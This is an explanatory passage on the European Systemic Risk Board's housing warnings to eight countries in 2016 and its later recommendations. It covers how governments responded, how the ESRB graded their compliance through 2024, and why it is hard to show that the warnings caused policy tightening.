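Sweden already limited home loans to 85% of the home's value. Under that limit, a household with an income of 628,000 kronor that buys a home for 3 million can borrow 2.55 million, or 406% of its income, which is the Swedish average. If the home's price rises 12% in a year, to 3.36 million, another household with the same income can borrow 2.856 million to buy it, or 455% of its income. Both loans comply because the largest permitted loan rises with the home's price. The limit protects the bank's collateral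 but does little to stop debt from growing faster than income.

In 2016 Sweden also began to require mortgage repayments. Borrowers who owe more than 70% of the home's value must pay off 2% of the loan each year, and those who owe between 50% and 70% must pay off 1%. The first household in the example would have to repay 51,000 kronor in its first year. The rule slows the growth of debt, but only for new loans.

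The ESRB concluded that Swedish policy was appropriate but might not be sufficient. Sweden had no tool that directly limited debt relative to income, and it was unclear whether its financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, had authority to introduce some possible measures. The ESRB also worried that trouble in Sweden could spread through the closely linked Nordic and Baltic banks.

### What the eight warnings were about

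The ESRB reached similar verdicts on most of the other countries.

| Country | Main weakness | Verdict on existing policy, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Fast growth in prices and mortgage lending, signs of looser lending | Appropriate, may not be sufficient |
| Belgium | Fast-rising household debt, some households already deep in debt | Appropriate for prices and household debt, not expected to be sufficient |
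| Denmark | Prices rising fast in the big cities, very high household debt | Appropriate, may not be sufficient |
| Finland | High and rising debt, concentrated in a small group | Sufficient for prices and banks, may not be for household debt |
| Luxembourg | High prices combined with rising household debt | Sufficient for banks, not for household debt; no measures against high prices |
| Netherlands | Very high household debt, often more than the home is worth | Appropriate, not expected to be sufficient |
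| Sweden | Overvalued homes, high and rising household debt | Appropriate, may not be sufficient |
| United Kingdom | Household debt and high prices, uncertain outlook after the referendum | Not assessed |

National averages did not show some of the danger. Finnish households as a whole owed 113% of their income in mid-2016, which was moderate by Nordic standards. But a tenth of them held almost half of the debt, and each of these households owed more than 300% of its income. In the Netherlands, about half of first-time buyers owed more than their home was worth.

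The ESRB found no direct near-term threat to banks from their home loans in any of the eight countries, but it was more concerned about indirect losses. When unemployment or interest rates rise, people with large mortgages usually cut other spending before they stop paying the bank. Shops and manufacturers then lose sales and some can't repay their own loans, so a mortgage boom can hurt banks even if most homeowners keep paying.

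### What governments replied

The ESRB sent the warnings to ministers in October and published them on 28 November. Sweden's reply came closest to full agreement. The Swedish government (2016) agreed that house prices and household debt were causes for concern, and it welcomed the publication of the analysis. It listed the measures it had taken but committed to no new ones, saying that it was too early to judge the new repayment rule and that any further action would need proper analysis first.

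The director of Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, also shared the ESRB's concern about debt in *Warning issued by the European Systemic Risk Board to Finland*. She used the warning to call publicly for a law that would let Finnish authorities limit loans relative to income, a power they lacked.

The Dutch and British replies focused on work already under way. In *Warning ESRB/2016/10* (2016), the Dutch Ministry of Finance welcomed the analysis and pointed to reforms it was phasing in, such as smaller tax deductions for mortgage interest. In *ESRB warning on medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector*, Britain's finance minister, Hammond (2016), neither accepted nor disputed the diagnosis. He explained that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was responsible for such risks and already limited loans that were large relative to borrowers' income.

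Denmark accepted part of the warning. In the Danish Government's *Reaction to the ESRB warning* (2016), the Minister of Business and Growth agreed that rising housing prices in some areas needed close monitoring. He denied that high gross debt was a significant risk in itself, because Danes also own homes and have large pension savings. Those assets are good evidence that households are solvent, but weaker evidence that they can pay next month's instalment, since someone who loses a job usually can't draw on a pension early. The minister conceded that households with high debt and interest-only or variable-rate loans were less robust.

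The Luxembourg Ministry of Finance (2016) disputed the warning's urgency. Its minister wrote that the authorities had found no imminent threat, that the danger was "not unique to Luxembourg", and that population growth and a strong economy explained the rise in prices. But the ESRB had not called the threat imminent, and it had warned seven other countries too. Strong demand may explain high home prices, but buyers still have to repay their mortgages if the economy weakens.

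Austria rejected the warning. In the Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *Views of the Austrian authorities on the Warning of the ESRB* (2016), a senior official called it "not justified". He argued that the ESRB had focused too much on the pace of change and too little on the low starting level. Household debt was 50.8% of GDP, lower than five years before. In Vienna, where prices had risen most, only about 18% of households owned their home and 6% had a mortgage.

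He also attacked the evidence for looser lending. Part of it came from an Austrian central bank survey of six banks, which the central bank had thought too unreliable to publish. Another central bank survey showed no major change. The ESRB had cautioned that the six-bank survey covered only 20–25% of home mortgages and that its sample changed over time. Austria was right that this was thin evidence for a claim about the whole country. But the warning also relied on rapid growth in prices and lending, which the survey's faults did not affect.

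### What had changed by September 2019

The ESRB (2019) followed up on the eight countries. Several had raised their countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use to absorb losses in bad ones. The table lists the main measures.

| Country | Measures and dates | Binding? | ESRB's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Law allowing limits on borrowers (December 2017); lending guidance (2018) | Guidance not binding; powers under the law not yet used | Seems sufficient |
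| Belgium | New extra capital charge on mortgages (2018) | Yes, for banks that use their own risk models | Not sufficient; borrower limits needed |
| Denmark | Wealth test for heavily indebted buyers in Copenhagen and Aarhus (2016); curbs on riskier loan types (2018); buffer raised to 1% (from 2018) | Wealth test began as guidelines; the rest binding | Buffers may be too small; borrower rules could be tighter |
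| Finland | Minimum risk weight of 15% (2017); loan cap cut from 90% to 85% of collateral, except for first homes (July 2018); extra capital buffer for some banks (2018); lending advice | Yes, except the advice | More may be needed; no power to set income limits |
| Luxembourg | Minimum risk weight of 15% (2016); buffer of 0.25% (from January 2020); draft law on borrower limits (December 2017) | Buffer binding; draft law not in force | Capital measures may not be enough; borrower limits needed |
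| Netherlands | Loan limit cut to 100% of the home's value (2018) | Yes | Too loose |
| Sweden | Repayment rules linked to home value (2016) and income (2018); buffer raised to 2.5% | Yes | Risks remain; tax and other reforms needed |
| United Kingdom | Buffer raised to 1% (2017–2018); annual stress tests | Buffer binding | Banks appear resilient |

The ESRB found that, of the eight countries, only Austria and the United Kingdom had left no systemic risks unaddressed. Delano's *Lux faces medium term vulnerabilities* reported that the other six received recommendations that year.

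The number of measures is a poor guide to how much governments did after the warnings, because some measures were already under way. The ESRB listed Sweden's first repayment rule as a measure taken "since 2016", but the Swedish government had already mentioned it in its reply to the warning. Luxembourg's risk committee recommended the minimum risk weight in July 2016, before the General Board voted on the warnings. The Dutch limit fell by one percentage point a year from 106% in 2012 to 100% in 2018, as scheduled. Sweden's income-linked repayment rule and Denmark's curbs on riskier loans are better examples of later action, though their dates alone don't show that the warnings caused them.

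The ESRB's arrows for changes in risk also need to be read with care. Belgium has a rising arrow for household debt, which had grown by four percentage points relative to income since 2015. Sweden has a level arrow, although its household debt grew by 14 points between 2016 and 2018, to 174% of disposable income. The arrows may be meant to show whether the danger was growing faster or slower, but the ESRB did not explain this.

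### Austria acts while rejecting the warning

The Austrian government disagreed most strongly with the warning, yet it received one of the two best verdicts. On 23 September 2016, the day after the General Board's vote, Austria's Financial Market Stability Board called on banks to lend cautiously. It also advised the finance minister to obtain the power to limit loans relative to home values and incomes. Austria's central bank belongs to the ESRB, so the authorities may have known a warning was coming. But they had already been discussing lending standards, and the minister did not receive formal notice until October.

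Parliament created the new powers in 2017. In 2018 the authorities told banks to ask for a 20% down payment and to keep borrowers' debt payments within 30–40% of income. This guidance wasn't binding, but supervisors began to check whether banks followed it.

A cooling market also helped Austria. Growth in house prices, after inflation, fell from 8.8% in mid-2016 to 0.1% in early 2017, before the law or the detailed guidance existed. By late 2018 it was back at 4%. Homes in Vienna were still about 22% overvalued, according to the central bank, and many new loans were still very large relative to the home's value. The ESRB gave Austria credit for measures that a new boom had not yet tested. The law was still an improvement, because the authorities could now respond to a boom without asking parliament first.

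### Belgium protects the banks

Belgium addressed the part of the problem that concerned banks by raising risk weights on mortgages, which determine how much of a loan counts when a supervisor calculates the capital a bank needs. Banks that used their own models gave Belgian mortgages an average weight of only 10%, and since 2014 the authorities had added five percentage points. The 2018 measure kept this addition and also raised each loan's original weight by a third.

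Take a mortgage of 200,000 euros and suppose that banks need capital equal to 10% of the weighted amount.

| | Average loan (weight 10%) | Riskier loan (weight 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital without any addition | 2,000 euros | 6,000 euros |
| With the earlier addition | 3,000 euros | 7,000 euros |
| With the 2018 measure | about 3,670 euros | 9,000 euros |

The new charge falls more heavily on the riskier loan, which gives banks some reason to avoid it. But a bank willing to set aside another 2,000 euros can still make the loan, and the household owes just as much. The earlier addition had little effect on mortgage prices. By 2018 more than a third of new Belgian loans exceeded 90% of the home's value, and almost a fifth required repayments of more than half the borrower's income.

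The ESRB described Belgium's two-part charge as following its warning. But the National Bank of Belgium had already announced in June 2016 that it intended to introduce the charge, and had planned to start it in May 2017 (ESRB, 2017). The warning may have strengthened the bank's case, but it did not prompt the plan. The ESRB also wanted a limit on borrowers, and Belgium had none by 2019.

### Luxembourg waits for a law

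Luxembourg's minister wrote in 2016 that the authorities were ready to act, but they needed a law to limit loans relative to home values or incomes. The government put a draft before parliament in December 2017, and parliament had not adopted it by September 2019.

Home loans grew by 6–7% a year between 2016 and 2018. If they kept growing at 6.5% a year, they rose by about 12% in the 21 months the draft had been before parliament. In the meantime, the authorities could raise capital requirements and collect better data on lending.

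### When the minister is the wrong person to ask

The ESRB addressed the warnings to ministers because the remedy might go beyond the powers of the macroprudential authority, which received only a copy. This was reasonable, since a central bank can't change the tax on homes, but a minister often can't carry out the remedy alone either.

Luxembourg and Finland both needed legislation, and Luxembourg's minister could propose a law but not pass it. In *No signs of overheating in the Finnish housing market*, the lobby group Finance Finland argued that limits tied to income would be hard to apply because households' circumstances change from year to year. It wanted Finland to gain experience with its existing tools first. Haastrup and Rismanchi (2017), in *Assessing vulnerabilities and policy stances*, noted that several member states had no borrower-based measures although their housing markets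 were vulnerable.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Policy Committee was mainly responsible for the decisions, so Hammond's reply largely described the committee's work. Sweden's supervisor had suggested limiting debt to 600% of income, according to Finance Sweden's *The role of macroprudential policy*, and the government proposed to widen the supervisor's mandate. If such a limit counted income the same way as the Swedish example, it would have allowed both loans in that example and affected only the most indebted buyers.

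Some causes of high house prices lie outside financial regulation. The ESRB concluded that Sweden had used its macroprudential tools actively and now needed to look at tax incentives for buying a home. Rent regulation there was also restricting the supply of rental housing. In Luxembourg, prices kept rising because of strong immigration and a shortage of land, which neither a finance minister nor a bank supervisor can quickly fix.

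Tax relief can matter more than a small change in a loan limit. In 2018 Dutch homeowners could deduct mortgage interest at a rate of up to 49.5%, and the government planned to cut that maximum to about 37% by 2023. A household that owes 6,000 euros a year in interest and deducts it at the top rate pays 3,030 euros after tax relief in 2018 and 3,780 under the 2023 rate, about a quarter more. Tax changes on this scale need political support from well beyond the supervisor.

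In the Netherlands, by contrast, the ESRB had written to the finance ministry, which could have started the change to the loan limit. The country's own Financial Stability Committee had recommended in 2015 lowering the limit to 90% of the home's value. The ministry did not start the change, and Dutch law did not require it to explain why.

The Dutch finance minister sent the ESRB's warning to parliament on the day it was published (Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën*, 2016). Members of the finance committee submitted written questions about the warning and about the Financial Stability Committee's meeting on 14 December, and received answers on 9 February 2017 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2017). The loan-to-value limit was still 100% in 2019, although the warning had reached both the ministry that controlled the limit and the parliament that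 could question it.

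## Housing recommendations of 2019 and 2021 and the grades they earned

On 27 June 2019 the ESRB's General Board adopted recommendations for six of the eight countries it had warned in 2016: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Their authorities had to carry out specific requests by set dates or explain why they had not, and the ESRB graded them three times. In all three rounds the Dutch government refused to lower its mortgage limit, yet the country's overall grade rose.

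### From warning to recommendation

In 2019 the ESRB found 11 countries in the European Economic Area whose policies, in its view, did not do enough about their housing risks. Six had already received a warning, so the ESRB issued them recommendations. The other five received a first warning. Austria and the United Kingdom received neither that year because the ESRB thought they had left no systemic risk unaddressed.

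The next assessment led to another round of alerts in December 2021, which the ESRB lists alongside the earlier ones.

| Countries | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | Warning | Recommendation | None |
| Austria | Warning | None | Recommendation |
| United Kingdom | Warning | None | None (had left the EU) |
| Germany | None | Warning | Recommendation |
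| Czech Republic, France, Iceland, Norway | None | Warning | None |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | None | None | Warning |

A warning did not automatically lead to a recommendation. Of the five countries that the ESRB first warned in 2019, only Germany received a recommendation in the next round. Less than two and a half years after its favourable verdict on Austria, whose 2018 guidance was not binding, the ESRB asked the country for binding limits.

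The ESRB's recommendations differed by country, but it mostly asked for more bank capital, closer monitoring, legal powers to limit mortgages, or the use of those limits. It also asked four countries to review the taxes and housing policies that encouraged households to borrow too much.

### Three rounds of grades

The ESRB published its grades in March 2021, February 2022 and September 2023. The first two sets described the situation in the previous October, and the third described the situation almost a year before its publication.

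| Country | March 2021 | February 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | Fully compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Finland | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Fully compliant |
| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
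| Sweden | Fully compliant | Largely compliant | Fully compliant |

The grades for the separate parts explain most of these changes. In the next table, "excused" means the ESRB accepted the reasons for inaction, and a dash means it did not assess the part in that round. The grades cover the content of each response, before the ESRB adds marks for proportionality and reporting.

| Country and part | Request | March 2021 | February 2022 | September 2023 |
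|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium A | Binding limits on borrowers | Largely | Largely | Largely |
| Denmark A | More bank capital | Excused | Fully | Fully |
| Denmark B1 | Monitoring | Largely | Fully | Fully |
| Denmark B2 | Tighter limits on borrowers | Excused | Materially non-compliant | Materially non-compliant |
| Denmark B3 | Higher down payment | Excused | Materially non-compliant | Materially non-compliant |
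| Denmark C | Tax and housing reform | – | – | Partially |
| Finland A1 | Law allowing more borrower limits | Partially | Materially non-compliant | – |
| Finland A2 | New definition of loan-to-value | Excused | Excused | – |
| Finland B1 | Non-binding income limits | Partially | Partially | Fully |
| Finland B2 | Binding income limits | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Luxembourg A | Law allowing borrower limits | Fully | Fully | – |
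| Luxembourg B1 | Non-binding limits until the law passes | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Luxembourg B2 | Binding limits | Largely | Largely | Largely |
| Luxembourg C | Tax and housing reform | – | – | Fully |
| Netherlands A | Government to act or explain at home | – | Materially non-compliant | – |
| Netherlands B1 | Lower loan-to-value limit | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |
| Netherlands B2 | New method for setting income limits | – | Not excused | – |
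| Netherlands C | More bank capital | Excused | Fully | Fully |
| Netherlands D | Tax and housing reform | – | – | Fully |
| Sweden A | Tax and housing reform | – | – | Fully |
| Sweden B1 | Monitoring | Largely | Largely | Fully |
| Sweden B2 | Tighter limits on borrowers | Excused | Partially | Excused |
| Sweden B3 | More bank capital | Excused | Fully | Fully |

Belgium has the steadiest record. The ESRB wanted binding limits, but in October 2019 the National Bank of Belgium issued expectations that lenders may depart from if they explain why. The ESRB still graded Belgium largely compliant because the share of loans that were large relative to the home's value had fallen materially. It is hard to tell how much the expectations contributed to this drop, because Flanders abolished a generous tax break for home buyers at almost the same time.

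Finland's rise to the top grade is harder to defend. The ESRB had asked it to pass a law allowing binding limits tied to income. In late 2021 the government was finishing a bill that left those limits out, and the ESRB marked the country down. A year later the law was still unchanged, but the ESRB no longer assessed whether Finland had passed the law it asked for, or whether it had introduced the binding limits, which it could not do without that law. Finland's grade in 2023 was therefore based only on one non-binding limit.

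That limit took effect in January 2023. Finland's supervisor asks banks to keep a borrower's debt payments within 60% of income after tax. Banks must calculate the payments using an interest rate of at least 6% for most loans and a term of no more than 25 years for all loans. A household with 4,000 euros a month after tax and no other debts can borrow about 372,000 euros, or almost eight years' income, so the limit prevents extreme loans but does little to restrict other large ones. Banks may also exceed the limit for 15% of their new home lending.

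### When the pandemic stopped being an excuse

In the first round the ESRB excused most inaction because tighter rules might have deepened the pandemic downturn. By October 2021 economies were recovering and house prices were rising quickly. The ESRB wrote that it could no longer accept the pandemic as an excuse, and it lowered the overall grades of Denmark, Finland and Sweden by one level each. It had also raised the weight of a measure's content from two-thirds to three-quarters of the grade, so reporting on time did less to offset weak measures.

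Supervisors responded quickly by raising capital requirements. Denmark and Sweden decided to rebuild the countercyclical buffers they had released in 2020, and the Dutch central bank introduced a measure it had postponed. None of the three countries tightened its limits on borrowers.

In June 2021, Denmark's own Systemic Risk Council recommended that only people borrowing less than 60% of their home's value should be able to take out interest-only mortgages. Danish households owed 247% of their income in 2020, the most in Europe, and many of the most indebted were paying back none of the principal. The minister decided not to follow the recommendation for the time being, and Denmark also rejected similar advice from the ESRB.

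In the third round, Denmark at first gave no answer on borrower limits. Its authorities explained that a caretaker government was in office after the election of 1 November 2022, the day after the ESRB's deadline. When the ESRB gave them a last chance to respond, they pointed to falling house prices and measures from 2014 to 2018. The ESRB objected that prices had fallen only after the period it was grading, and that the measures were already in place when it found Danish policy inadequate.

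Denmark's overall grade then dropped again, possibly because its report was late. Under the ESRB's published weights, its score comes to 0.64, just below the 0.65 where "largely compliant" normally starts. Late reporting lowered the score by 0.06. This is an estimate, because the ESRB gave part B as a whole a lower grade than those weights produce. If the estimate is right, Denmark could have kept its previous grade by sending its report on time, without changing any mortgage rules.

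Sweden did not tighten its limits on borrowers in any round, but its grade for that decision changed twice. The ESRB excused the inaction during the pandemic, graded it partially compliant during the boom, and excused it again after inflation and interest rates rose. For the last assessment, Sweden's supervisor submitted a detailed study showing that most new borrowers had enough income to absorb higher costs.

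The same study also found that about 5% of new borrowers could run short of cash by the end of 2023, or almost 14% if conditions became much worse. The outlook was similar for people who had borrowed in 2021, near the peak in prices. A tighter limit might have helped them if it had been introduced before they borrowed, but by 2022 it was too late.

The ESRB had better evidence from Sweden than from Denmark, which is a fair reason to treat the two countries differently. But it was less consistent about timing. It refused to count the fall in Danish prices, yet in the same round it accepted a Swedish explanation that relied partly on falling prices.

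In these cases, the ESRB seldom considered it a good time to tighten limits on borrowers. Only one of its three checks, in October 2021, fell in a clear upswing. The October 2020 check came during the pandemic, and by October 2022 mortgage rates had jumped. Annual growth in EU house prices slowed from 10.2% in late 2021 to 3.6% in late 2022, so a country that delayed through 2021 soon had a reasonable argument for delaying further.

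### Luxembourg's law and its mortgage limit

When the ESRB published its recommendation in September 2019, a bill to limit mortgages had been before Luxembourg's parliament for 21 months. The new legal framework was in place by 4 December. The recommendation may have helped speed up the bill, but the government had drafted it long before.

Luxembourg's law lets the authorities limit a loan's size relative to the home's value, its size relative to income, the share of income that goes to repayments, and the length of the loan. In January 2021 they used only the first power, setting loan-to-value caps that vary by type of borrower and apply to banks, insurers and other professional lenders. They also asked other countries to apply the caps to their own banks' lending in Luxembourg. This closes the kind of loophole that weakened national rules on foreign-currency loans.

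Luxembourg declined to use the income limits. In 2021 it argued that they could deepen a downturn and that the new caps needed time to work. A year later it cited rising interest rates and inflation. The ESRB graded the binding limits largely compliant and suggested that adding income limits might help. Household debt was still about 180% of income. New loans above 80% of the home's value had become less common, and lending had slowed, but the ESRB could not separate the effect of the caps from that of the pandemic.

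Luxembourg was the only country to be fully compliant in all three rounds, but part of its score came from a request that no longer mattered. The ESRB had asked for non-binding limits until the law passed. Luxembourg sensibly skipped them to concentrate on the law, and the ESRB excused it. However, the ESRB kept awarding full marks on that request after the binding caps were in force.

In 2023 Luxembourg scored about 0.95. If the ESRB had dropped the obsolete request and moved that request's weight to the binding limits, the score would have been 0.89, below the 0.90 needed for the top grade. Two of the six assessors in the last two rounds worked for Luxembourg authorities, although the rules barred them from grading their own institutions.

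### The Dutch ministry and the Dutch central bank

The Dutch recommendation went to two institutions with different powers. The finance ministry could lower the limit on new mortgages, which was 100% of the home's value. The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), could make banks hold more capital.

DNB had planned a minimum risk weight for mortgages but postponed it on 17 March 2020 because of the pandemic. The ESRB excused the delay in the first round. On 21 June 2021 DNB decided to go ahead, and the measure took effect in January 2022.

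The formula weights the part of a loan up to 55% of the home's value at 12% and the rest at 45%. The table shows the results for a home worth 300,000 euros, assuming that banks need capital equal to 10% of the weighted amount.

| Loan | Share of home's value | Average risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 euros | 80% | 22.3% | 5,355 euros |
| 270,000 euros | 90% | 24.8% | 6,705 euros |
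| 300,000 euros | 100% | 26.9% | 8,055 euros |

The weights set a minimum for the average across a bank's mortgages, so the actual cost of one loan depends on the rest of the bank's portfolio. They apply only to banks that calculate risk with their own models, and they exempt mortgages with the national guarantee. The table still shows how the two policies differ. A 90% limit would prevent a buyer from borrowing the last 30,000 euros, whereas DNB's formula lets the bank lend it by setting aside another 1,350 euros.

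The ministry left the limit at 100% and repeated its earlier arguments about existing rules and first-time buyers. By the third round, the governing parties had committed in their coalition agreement not to reduce it. The ESRB noted that about 55% of new mortgages to first-time buyers were above 90% and house prices had risen by 13% in the second quarter of 2021. It said the ministry had supplied no analysis showing the risk was already low enough.

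Dutch representatives later told the ESRB that affordable housing was their priority, but they did not dispute its conclusions about financial stability. After three rounds, the two sides largely agreed on the danger but disagreed about how much weight to give it. A lower loan limit excludes buyers without savings, but where homes are scarce, larger loans can also push up the prices those buyers pay.

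The Dutch score rose from about 0.50 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2023 mainly because the ESRB graded different parts. It no longer assessed two requests on which the Netherlands had done badly, and it added tax and housing reform, which earned full marks. Without that new part, the score would have been 0.56, which is still only partially compliant.

In one of the discontinued requests, the ESRB asked the Dutch government to adopt a domestic version of the ESRB's own mechanism, so that the government would have to act on recommendations from the country's Financial Stability Committee or explain why it had not. The government replied that such a duty would not fit the Dutch constitutional system and that parliament could already question ministers. The ESRB accepted the constitutional argument but thought the existing arrangement was too weak. A law that took effect in July 2023 gave the committee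 a statutory basis, which the ESRB welcomed.

### Germany chooses capital over limits

The ESRB published its first grades for the 2021 recommendations in July 2024. It graded both Germany and Austria fully compliant, although together they had carried out only three of the six parts of their recommendations.

| Country and part | Request | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany A | Loan-to-value limit, binding or not | Excused |
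| Germany B | More bank capital | Fully |
| Germany D1 | Monitoring | Largely |
| Germany D2 | Income limits if monitoring shows a need | Excused |
| Austria A | Binding limits on borrowers | Fully |
| Austria B | More bank capital | Excused |

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, introduced a general capital buffer of 0.75% from February 2023 and an additional 2% buffer for home loans, designed to cover losses if home prices fell by 30% and unemployment rose sharply. For a 300,000-euro mortgage with a risk weight of 20%, the buffers apply to 60,000 euros, so the bank needs 1,200 euros of capital for the mortgage buffer and 450 euros for the general one. The total is about half a percent of the loan, and the borrower can still take out as much as before.

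BaFin did not set a loan-to-value limit. In January 2022 it publicly urged banks to lend cautiously, particularly when a loan was large relative to the home's value. It later cited figures from one mortgage broker, whose customers borrowed an average of 83% of the home's value in 2019 and 73% in late 2022. The broker's customers may not represent the whole market, although a BaFin survey and a survey of banks also suggested lending had become stricter.

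The ESRB accepted this explanation with clear reservations. It wrote that a limit would have been prudent and unlikely to do much harm, and that public appeals probably have less effect than even a non-binding limit. A limit well above what most borrowers were using would have done little harm in Germany in 2022, but it would have mattered later, because loan sizes fell mainly in response to higher interest rates. If rates drop, borrowers may again want larger loans, and BaFin will have to introduce a limit during the upswing, when lenders and buyers are most likely to oppose it.

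Germany also lacked the legal power to set binding limits based on income. In a separate part of the recommendation, the ESRB asked Germany to create that power, with a report due by 30 June 2025. The top grade of 2024 therefore did not cover this request, which needed an act of parliament.

### Austria's binding limits and their expiry

Unlike Germany, Austria set binding limits on home loans. From August 2022, its Financial Market Authority capped loans at 90% of the home's value, repayments at 40% of the borrower's income, and loan terms at 35 years. Banks could exceed these limits for up to 20% of their lending, and faced fines if they exceeded that share. The authority eased the rules slightly in April 2023, for example for people who needed a bridging loan.

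The limit on repayments allows smaller loans when interest rates rise. Suppose a household earns 4,000 euros a month after tax and wants a home for 400,000 euros. The loan-to-value limit allows it to borrow 360,000 euros, whatever the interest rate. Repayments may not exceed 1,600 euros a month. Over 35 years, that pays for a loan of about 522,000 euros at 1.5% interest but only 338,000 at 4.5%. At the higher rate, the household's income therefore restricts the loan more than the home's value does.

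This is useful because the household can afford less debt at 4.5%. But the rule also restricts borrowing most when sales are already falling, so it is easy to blame for a weak housing market. The ESRB reported that the share of loans above the limits had decreased, but rising interest rates were reducing demand for mortgages at the same time, so the limits probably explain only part of the decrease.

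The regulation expired at the end of June 2025, and Austria went back to non-binding guidance. The ESRB's grade reflects the rules in place in June 2023, so Austria is still rated "fully compliant" with the request for binding limits, although it no longer has them.

The regulation's expiry also weakens Austria's excuse for not requiring extra capital, because the authorities had argued partly that the binding limits were controlling the risk in new loans. In 2024 the ESRB advised Austria to consider extra capital or different limits if the existing ones proved ineffective, and their expiry calls for the same reassessment.

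### Which requests countries met

The eight recommendations had 29 parts that came up for assessment at least once. The table counts each part once and uses its latest grade.

| Kind of request | Parts | Fully or largely carried out | Inaction excused | Neither | Not graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal powers and definitions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
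| Limits on borrowers | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tax and housing reform | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 15 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Countries did best on the recommendations about capital and monitoring. Supervisors or ministers can usually take these steps under existing law, and no home buyer loses a loan directly because of them. The ESRB most often requested limits on borrowers, but countries carried out fewer than a third of those requests. Only Austria and Luxembourg introduced new binding limits.

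Luxembourg was also the only country to pass the law the ESRB wanted. Finland's government planned a narrower law, and the Dutch government rejected a duty to act or explain. The ESRB's pressure therefore had the least visible success where an authority needed parliament to pass a law or would have had to turn buyers away.

The ESRB set a low standard for tax and housing reform, which may be why it looks like an exception. It assessed only whether the reforms were heading in the right direction, not whether they were complete or would contain the risk. The Netherlands earned full marks partly for bringing forward a cut in tax relief on mortgage interest and for planning 100,000 new homes a year, though it built 74,000 in 2022. Sweden also earned full marks, mostly for making it easier to build, though the ESRB's list of its reforms includes no cut in tax relief on mortgage interest. Denmark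 openly kept its tax relief and was graded partially compliant.

The ESRB's count of actions is unreliable. It wrote in 2023 that the six countries had acted on 13 of 18 parts of its recommendations and done nothing on four, with one part ungraded. Denmark had adopted no measure in response to the ESRB's two requests for tighter borrower rules, but the ESRB gave it a grade meant for action on both because the authorities had studied the problem. The ESRB's totals are wrong however those two parts are classified, since counting them as actions gives 14 actions and three inactions, and counting them as inactions gives 12 and five.

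Countries could also earn good grades while their risks remained high. Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden were fully compliant in 2023, yet the ESRB's indicators showed pronounced risk from household debt in all three. Belgium had only medium risk on that measure and received a lower grade. One reason is that limits on new loans affect total debt slowly. If a country replaces a tenth of its mortgages each year, nine-tenths of the debt still predates the limit after one year, and half does after five.

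In February 2024 the ESRB updated its assessment of European housing markets. It said that risk was growing more slowly or had stopped growing in most countries as interest rates rose, but that the risk already built up remained significant. Its overall assessment of most countries had not changed since 2021, although several had introduced new measures since then. In March 2026 it still classed real estate as an elevated systemic risk.

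## Testing whether warnings change policy or markets

In its 2024 review, the ESRB wrote that its housing warnings had "triggered a tightening of measures" in all 18 countries that received one. Showing that the warnings caused the tightening is much harder than counting the countries that tightened, because the ESRB warns countries whose housing risks are rising, and those risks give national authorities a reason to act even without a warning.

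### Why a before-and-after count misleads

Suppose house prices are rising dangerously in 20 countries and are steady in ten others. The ESRB warns ten of the 20. Within three years, eight of the ten warned countries tighten their mortgage rules, as do six of the ten unwarned countries with rising prices and one of the ten with steady prices.

| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect of a warning |
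|---|---|---|
| Warned countries before and after | 8 of 10 tightened | 80 percentage points |
| Warned countries and all unwarned ones | 80% minus 35% (7 of 20) | 45 percentage points |
| Warned countries and similar unwarned ones | 80% minus 60% (6 of 10) | 20 percentage points |

The comparison with similar countries suggests that about six of the eight decisions attributed to the warnings in the before-and-after count would have happened anyway.

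House prices can mislead in the same way. If annual price growth falls from 9% to 4% in the warned countries and from 8% to 4% in similar unwarned ones, the warnings account for at most one percentage point of the five-point fall. This calculation, called a difference in differences, works only if price growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the warnings.

With so few countries, chance matters too. If warnings had no effect and 14 of the 20 risky countries were going to tighten anyway, ten countries picked at random from the 20 would still include eight or more of those 14 about 31% of the time. A gap of nine against four would be far more persuasive, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

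### Finding a fair comparison

The ESRB did not choose at random which countries to warn. In 2021, for example, it issued its warnings after finding that housing risks had continued to increase in several countries.

When deciding whether to warn a country, the ESRB also considers whether its policies are strong enough, which can bias a comparison of warned and unwarned countries in the opposite direction. Of two countries with the same housing boom, the one with slower authorities is more likely to get a warning. If those authorities stay slow, the warned group will look unresponsive even if the warnings helped.

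The three countries that the ESRB studied closely in 2016 but did not warn are an imperfect comparison group for those it warned. It chose not to warn Slovakia partly because the authorities there were already responding. If Slovakia then tightened without a warning, we could infer little about what Sweden or Belgium would have done without one.

The threat of a warning may also affect countries that never receive one. The ESRB argues that national authorities act early because they know a warning or recommendation will follow if they don't. Suppose ten risky countries receive warnings and ten don't, and that only four in each group would have tightened policy without the ESRB. The threat leads two more unwarned countries to tighten, while the threat and the warnings together lead four more warned countries to do so. The ESRB has then caused six extra decisions to tighten, but comparing the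 eight warned countries that tightened with the six unwarned ones would show an effect of only two.

Countries may act early to avoid a warning, which would be a good reason not to dismiss a small measured effect. The argument is also convenient for any institution with little evidence of results, because no warning is issued when a country acts early. The ESRB supports the argument by reasoning about incentives and has not estimated how many countries acted for this reason.

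### No direct test of the ESRB's warnings

No published study appears to estimate the effect of ESRB warnings or recommendations on policy, mortgage lending, house prices or bank shares by comparing countries that received them with similar countries that did not.

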